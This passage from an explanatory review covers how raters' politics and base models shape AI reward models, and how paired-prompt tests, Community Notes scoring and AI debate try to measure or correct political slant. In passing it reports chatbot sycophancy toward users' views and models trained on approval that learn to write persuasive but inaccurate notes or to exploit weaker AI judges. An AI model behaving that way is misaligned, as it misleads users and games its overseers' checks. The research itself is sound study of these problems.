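The closest match is *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), which had Republicans, Democrats and independents label whether comments on news about LGBTQ+ people contained "hope speech". Raters from different parties labelled the comments differently. The researchers then trained one model on each group's labels, and the models also differed along political lines, though they agreed with each other more than the raters had. This shows that the choice of raters can change a model's judgements, but the study did not test whether party would matter as much when annotators compare two chatbot replies.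 The three groups may also have differed in more than politics.

Bias in reward models themselves is harder to trace to raters. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had AI write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. By itself, this result would be expected if left-leaning annotators had favoured their own views.

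But Fulay and colleagues also trained new reward models without any preference data, using only pairs of true and false statements. Most were about science and everyday facts, and the few that touched on politics were removed. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Annotators' preference for agreement cannot explain that result. Differences in wording between the true and false statements did not explain most of it either, and the researchers leave the cause open. The lean also varied by topic. It was strong on climate and labour unions, but on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher.

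Elle compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions and got a rather different result. The models' scores came closest to the opinions of people in the South with less formal education, and were further from those of people with more extreme political views. Models from OpenAssistant and UltraRM were in both studies, so the method probably accounts for much of the difference. Elle measured how closely a model's scores across all the answer options matched the spread of a group's answers. A reward model that scores all the options about equally will look most like a group whose members disagree. These are correlations, and Elle had no record of the politics of the people whose choices trained the models.

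A reward model usually starts as a language model, and some of its preferences come from that model's earlier training on text. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

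The same differences appeared in the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting models, with identical data and settings, and the differences persisted. The starting model therefore affects the scores, and preference data need not overwrite what a model learned earlier. The experiment does not show where the political lean comes from, because love and freedom don't correspond to left and right.

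Researchers disagree about how much that earlier text contributes to the lean. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) names the text as one of four causes, alongside human feedback, the liberal outlook of academic ethics and safety training. It also reports that further training generally moved models leftward. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) doubts that models simply absorb the lean from text. He argues that it follows from training them to be harmless and honest, because avoiding harm and accepting scientific consensus fit more easily with left-wing positions. His paper is an opinion piece, and many conservatives would dispute its account of what counts as harm.

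If Hagendorff is right, annotators could produce a left-leaning model just by following a developer's guidelines, without favouring their own opinions. Replacing half of them with conservatives would then change little, as long as the conservatives followed the same guidelines.

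## Trials of ways to correct for raters' views

Raters' own views affect what looks neutral to them, and developers have two broad ways to deal with this. They can measure slant without asking anyone what looks neutral, or they can keep using human judgements and correct for each rater's views.

### Mirrored requests

A paired-prompt test asks a model for the same thing from opposite sides of an issue and compares the replies. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes one pair from the AI company's test. One request asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue the opposite. Suppose the model answers the first with three detailed paragraphs and the second with a few bullet points. Each reply is meant to argue one side, so the grader only has to judge whether the two are comparable in depth, evidence and effort.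 A supporter of the law who saw nothing wrong with the first reply alone could notice the difference when shown both.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, for tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Anthropic's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
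| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The small gaps between the top-scoring models mean little, because Anthropic tested some models with their system prompts and others, including GPT-5 and Gemini, without one. It found that a system prompt can noticeably change a model's even-handedness.

Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. A model can therefore score well on even-handedness while giving mostly one-sided replies, as long as it argues equally well for each side. That is reasonable when users ask for a persuasive essay. But if Ruth asks why gun control works, Carl asks why it fails, and each gets an equally strong case for what they already believe, the pair of replies would also earn a perfect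 score. A paired-prompt test thus detects a fixed slant but can miss sycophancy toward both sides.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation has a different design, which can detect some of this sycophancy. For each of 100 topics, OpenAI wrote five questions, ranging in wording from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply separately from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, and amplifying the user's stance counted as bias. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and strongly charged liberal ones produced the most. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

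OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. This estimate covers replies on every subject, and few users ask politically slanted questions, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT's replies are biased in political conversations.

Fu and colleagues isolated sycophancy more directly. Besides counting faults in the replies, they scored how far each model's stance moved when the prompt revealed the user's opinion or political group. Scoring the shift removes the model's default slant and any constant lean in the AI judges. The models that shifted most towards a stated opinion were not always the ones that shifted most towards a group label, so testing only one kind of cue can miss a problem. The shifts are also harder to measure than the defaults. Pairs of judges ranked the default leanings very similarly (correlations of at least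 0.91), but agreed less on the shifts caused by an opinion and a group label together (0.38 to 0.76).

Newer tests extend the paired method. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models analyse legally equivalent situations involving different countries, and all seven models tested treated these pairs less evenly than control pairs. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a judge that scores the asymmetry between paired topics from 0 to 2 and records which side benefits, so a developer can tell a consistent lean from unevenness that favours neither side overall. Anthropic still includes political even-handedness among its evaluations in 2026.

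### Default stances across millions of prompts

A few hundred test questions may not resemble what people ask chatbots. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real chatbot conversations. They combined these with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, to produce 2,490,576 prompts. They ran a sample of 1,000 templates on eight models from late 2024 and had another model classify the stance of each reply.

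Röttger and colleagues counted a stance as a model's default on an issue if at least half of the model's replies to the neutral wording took that stance. GPT-4o-mini had a default on 180 of the 212 issues. The default was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of these and for or against on the other 111. The eight models had very similar defaults. On the 20 issues where the researchers compared the models with US voters' opinions, all eight were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

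A consistent stance can be appropriate. Twenty-five of the issues in IssueBench concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, and few people would want a model to stay neutral on those. IssueBench can show that a model usually writes in favour of something, but people still have to decide whether that stance is acceptable.

### Who sets the standard, and who grades?

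Developers choose the topics, write the marking instructions and often supply the grader. Anthropic used its own grader to mark both its own models and their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the test during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", so developers also had a political reason to show that their models were neutral.

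Anthropic checked whether the results depended on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The AI graders' higher agreement could still reflect a shared political lean, since most tests place AI models left of centre.

Even the remaining disagreements involved different ideas of fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade because that reply had not done what the user asked.

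Comparing two essays side by side doesn't remove a grader's bias when the essays argue for opposite sides. For example, a grader who finds arguments for gun control slightly too convincing might give every essay for it one mark too many and every essay against it one too few, which skews each comparison by two marks.

| Model | True marks, for / against gun control | Grader's marks, for / against |
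|---|---|---|
| Helps both sides equally | 7 / 7 | 8 / 6 |
| Helps opponents of gun control more | 6 / 8 | 7 / 7 |

The slanted model looks perfectly fair, but the difference between the models is unchanged because the grader's error adds two marks to each model's gap. Like the public surveys, a paired test with a grader who leans to one side is better at comparing models than at finding the neutral point.

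Even-handedness can also conflict with accuracy. An honest model will write a weaker reply to a request for evidence that human activity is not warming the climate than to a request for evidence that it is. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate as well as even-handed, but the test measures only even-handedness, opposing views and refusals.

### Approval from both sides

Human raters can still provide useful information if the developer knows how their views affect their ratings. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, estimates this from the ratings themselves. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm decides which notes the public sees. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe the formula:

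*rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The algorithm counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. It has no data on anyone's politics. It finds the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings, so raters who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers. In practice, these numbers correspond closely to left and right.

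Suppose the overall mean is 0.5 and no rater is unusually lenient. Ninety raters share Ruth's viewpoint of +1, and ten share Carl's viewpoint of −1.

| Note | Approval by people like Ruth | Approval by people like Carl | Overall approval | Note's quality | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases one side | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 | +0.5 |
| Pleases both sides | 90% | 90% | 90% | +0.4 | 0 |

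These notes would get the same result in a simple vote. Under the formula, the first note's predicted rating is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 from Ruth and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 from Carl. Viewpoint explains all of the first note's approval, so its quality is zero. The public sees only notes with a quality of at least 0.40, so the second note would just qualify. People like Ruth outnumber people like Carl nine to one, but they can't get the first note published by themselves.

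If no one like Carl had rated the first note, any quality and viewpoint that added up to 0.5 would fit the ratings. The algorithm chooses between these combinations by penalising quality (squared) five times as heavily as viewpoint (squared). With many ratings, it would attribute about 0.42 to viewpoint and only 0.08 to quality. A note therefore needs approval from raters on the other side to get a high score.

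Wojcik and colleagues tested the selected notes in surveys of Twitter users. In April 2022, people who saw the notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who did not, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey comparing ways of selecting notes, the share of people who found the notes helpful was higher for the algorithm's choices than for the baselines', by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Still, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the algorithm's notes helpful.

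The method corrects only for disagreements it can represent. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X's algorithm places each rater on a single axis. If secular people in both parties liked a note and religious people in both parties disliked it, a left–right axis could not represent that split. With enough secular raters, the algorithm could classify the note as broadly helpful.

### Cross-party approval and truth

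Agreement across parties often goes with accuracy. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Ordinary people can also identify unreliable sources to some extent. In a study by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, described in Pacific Standard's *The Left and Right Both Distrust Partisan News*, nearly 2,000 Americans rated 60 news sites. Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream sites much more than highly partisan or fake ones, and their ratings agreed closely with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

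But people on both sides can share a mistake, as many Americans do about rent control and tax cuts. Both sides might then reject an accurate note, and the algorithm would give it a low quality score. The version that Wojcik and colleagues describe also excluded raters who disagreed too often with the provisional verdicts. This rule and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of all raters and ratings. The rules guard against careless or malicious raters, but they can also remove people who notice an error that both sides have missed.

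Training an AI system to win cross-party approval could weaken the link between approval and accuracy. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose a reward model that predicts how different kinds of raters would judge a note, calculates the note's expected quality and uses that as the training reward. They warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive, seemingly neutral but inaccurate notes. It might also adopt a bland style that offends nobody.

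Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI-written notes on X itself, though they did not train their model on this reward. They compared 1,614 notes written by their system with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The gap was almost the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. X labels AI notes, so the ratings may also reflect attitudes to AI.

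X has since put a similar idea into practice. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe an AI writer that produced 52% of the notes X showed the public during four weeks in June 2026. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that received extra training on Community Notes data. Other parts of the system choose promising posts, reject weak drafts and delete notes that raters seem likely to reject, so the training alone can't explain the system's success. That success was also measured by raters' approval, and Miller and colleagues did not check whether the AI notes were more accurate than human ones.

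Everyone who rates a note sees the same text, but a chatbot writes each reply for one user. If only Ruth rates a reply written for her, the formula has no rating from Carl to compare with hers. With users' permission, a chatbot developer would also have to show a sample of their conversations to raters on both sides.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a simpler change, selecting or weighting raters to form a representative panel. Across 15,000 rankings, the model trained on the most strictly selected panel scored 0.45 higher on the Bradley-Terry scale than the model trained on all raters, equivalent to winning about 61% of the time. Choosing or weighting raters this way can correct a fixed slant caused by the mix of raters, but not sycophancy.

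### Changing the rater's task

A developer can ask raters about their views instead of inferring them. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) recorded the partisanship of people who evaluated notes on a nine-point scale, and asked about fairness separately from relevance, readability, sources and overall helpfulness. With such records, an analyst can estimate an answer's slant using the earlier formula, *perceived slant = s − k·r*. Suppose Ruth, at +8, sees no slant in an answer and Carl, at −8, sees a slant of +4. Then *s − 8k = 0* and *s + 8k = 4*, so the slant, *s*, is +2 and the pull of their views, *k*, is 0.25. Unlike a simple average, this estimate doesn't change if the panel contains more people like Ruth.

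The calculation assumes that both sides' views shift their ratings by the same amount and that zero on the scale is neutral. The ratings alone can't confirm either assumption, which is why the Beirut ratings were consistent with two different accounts of the coverage.

Using only people with no stake in the dispute avoids the calculation but relies on the same idea of a neutral person. In Li and Bakker's study, raters whom the algorithm classed as neutral favored AI notes by almost the same margin as left-leaning raters did, and by a much larger margin than right-leaning raters did. The neutral raters may have been right, but being classed as neutral does not prove it. People with no stake may also know less about the subject and so miss what a one-sided answer leaves out.

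Another approach is to change how people with strong views think about what they read. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), using the earlier design with mixed evidence on the death penalty. They asked some supporters and opponents to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking people to be unbiased made no real difference, but those who imagined the opposite result no longer favoured the study that supported their view and did not report becoming more extreme.

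The bias blind spot would explain why the request to be unbiased failed. Imagining the opposite result instead gives people a specific comparison to make. An annotator could ask, "Would I accept this evidence if the answer supported the other side?" A paired-prompt test produces the opposite answer, so the annotator doesn't have to imagine it. Neither method helps an annotator who doesn't know enough to notice a missing fact.

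Warnings about bias have worked poorly. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general warning made almost no difference, and warnings of a partisan lean made members of both parties suspicious of the same model. Telling people which way a system leans can therefore replace one misjudgement with another.

### Giving raters opposing arguments

A rater may miss a fault because nobody has pointed it out. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Its supporters hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 34 judges who held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptics. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a discussion with a single GPT-4o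 adviser that argued for a randomly chosen answer.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate led to higher final accuracy than the single adviser did, by 10 percentage points overall and 15 among mainstream judges. The difference of about 5 points among sceptics was not statistically significant.

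In the sessions with a single adviser, only 19% of the judges who started with a wrong answer ended with the right one if the adviser supported their answer, compared with 75% if it argued for the right answer. But among judges who were right at first, only 49% were still right at the end if the adviser argued for the wrong answer. A developer therefore can't fix sycophancy just by making a chatbot contradict people.

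The experiment is a weaker test of prior beliefs than it may seem, because mainstream and sceptical judges began with almost the same accuracy. Their general beliefs about COVID-19 apparently had little effect on whether they were right about these claims. Among judges who were most confident at the start, debate corrected 33% of wrong answers and the single adviser corrected 42%, but the difference was not significant. Debate's main advantage was that fewer people abandoned correct answers.

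In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) linked people's beliefs and answers more closely. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and recruited people so that about half held a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person then judged a more specific claim that someone with the false belief would be led to get wrong. The full study included 507 people.

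Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It did not improve after a discussion with a single adviser (51% before, 49% after). When the researchers combined independent votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Group discussion after the debate did not raise accuracy further. The gains were substantial, but at least 35% of the final judgements were still wrong, and people may give up a mistaken belief about supersonic aircraft more easily than a political one.

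Debate did not reliably help AI judges. Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold the false general beliefs. After debate, these judges' accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated their human participants. When debaters knew the judges' profiles, these AI judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human participants. The results may differ because Carro and colleagues gave their judges beliefs that pointed directly to the wrong answer.

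Neither team trained its debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite other work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses. A debater rewarded for persuading people could similarly learn to appeal to what they already believe. Both experiments also used claims with known answers. If a debate shows Ruth the best arguments against gun control, researchers have no answer key for checking whether she weighed them fairly.

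### Comparison by type of failure

The corrections fail in different places, so a good result on one test can hide a failure that another would reveal.

| Correction | Fixed slant | Sycophancy | Factual error that both sides share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-prompt test | Detects it, but a leaning grader shifts the neutral point | Misses it if the model serves both sides equally | Misses it |
| Comparing replies with and without the user's views | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
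| Scoring by cross-party approval | Discounts it along the axis the algorithm uses | Discounts it only if both sides rate the same reply | Can reward it |
| Imagining the opposite | May help raters notice it | May help raters notice it in replies that agree with them | Little help without further knowledge |
| AI debate | Experiments tested accuracy, not slant | Ensures that the rater hears an opposing case | Can correct it if one debater argues for the truth |

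The last column is the hardest to fill with ratings of any kind. If Ruth and Carl share a false belief, comparing their views or balancing their numbers won't reveal it. Debate can help by presenting evidence that neither had considered, but only if someone suspects the belief enough to make it the subject. Otherwise, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on what raters believe.
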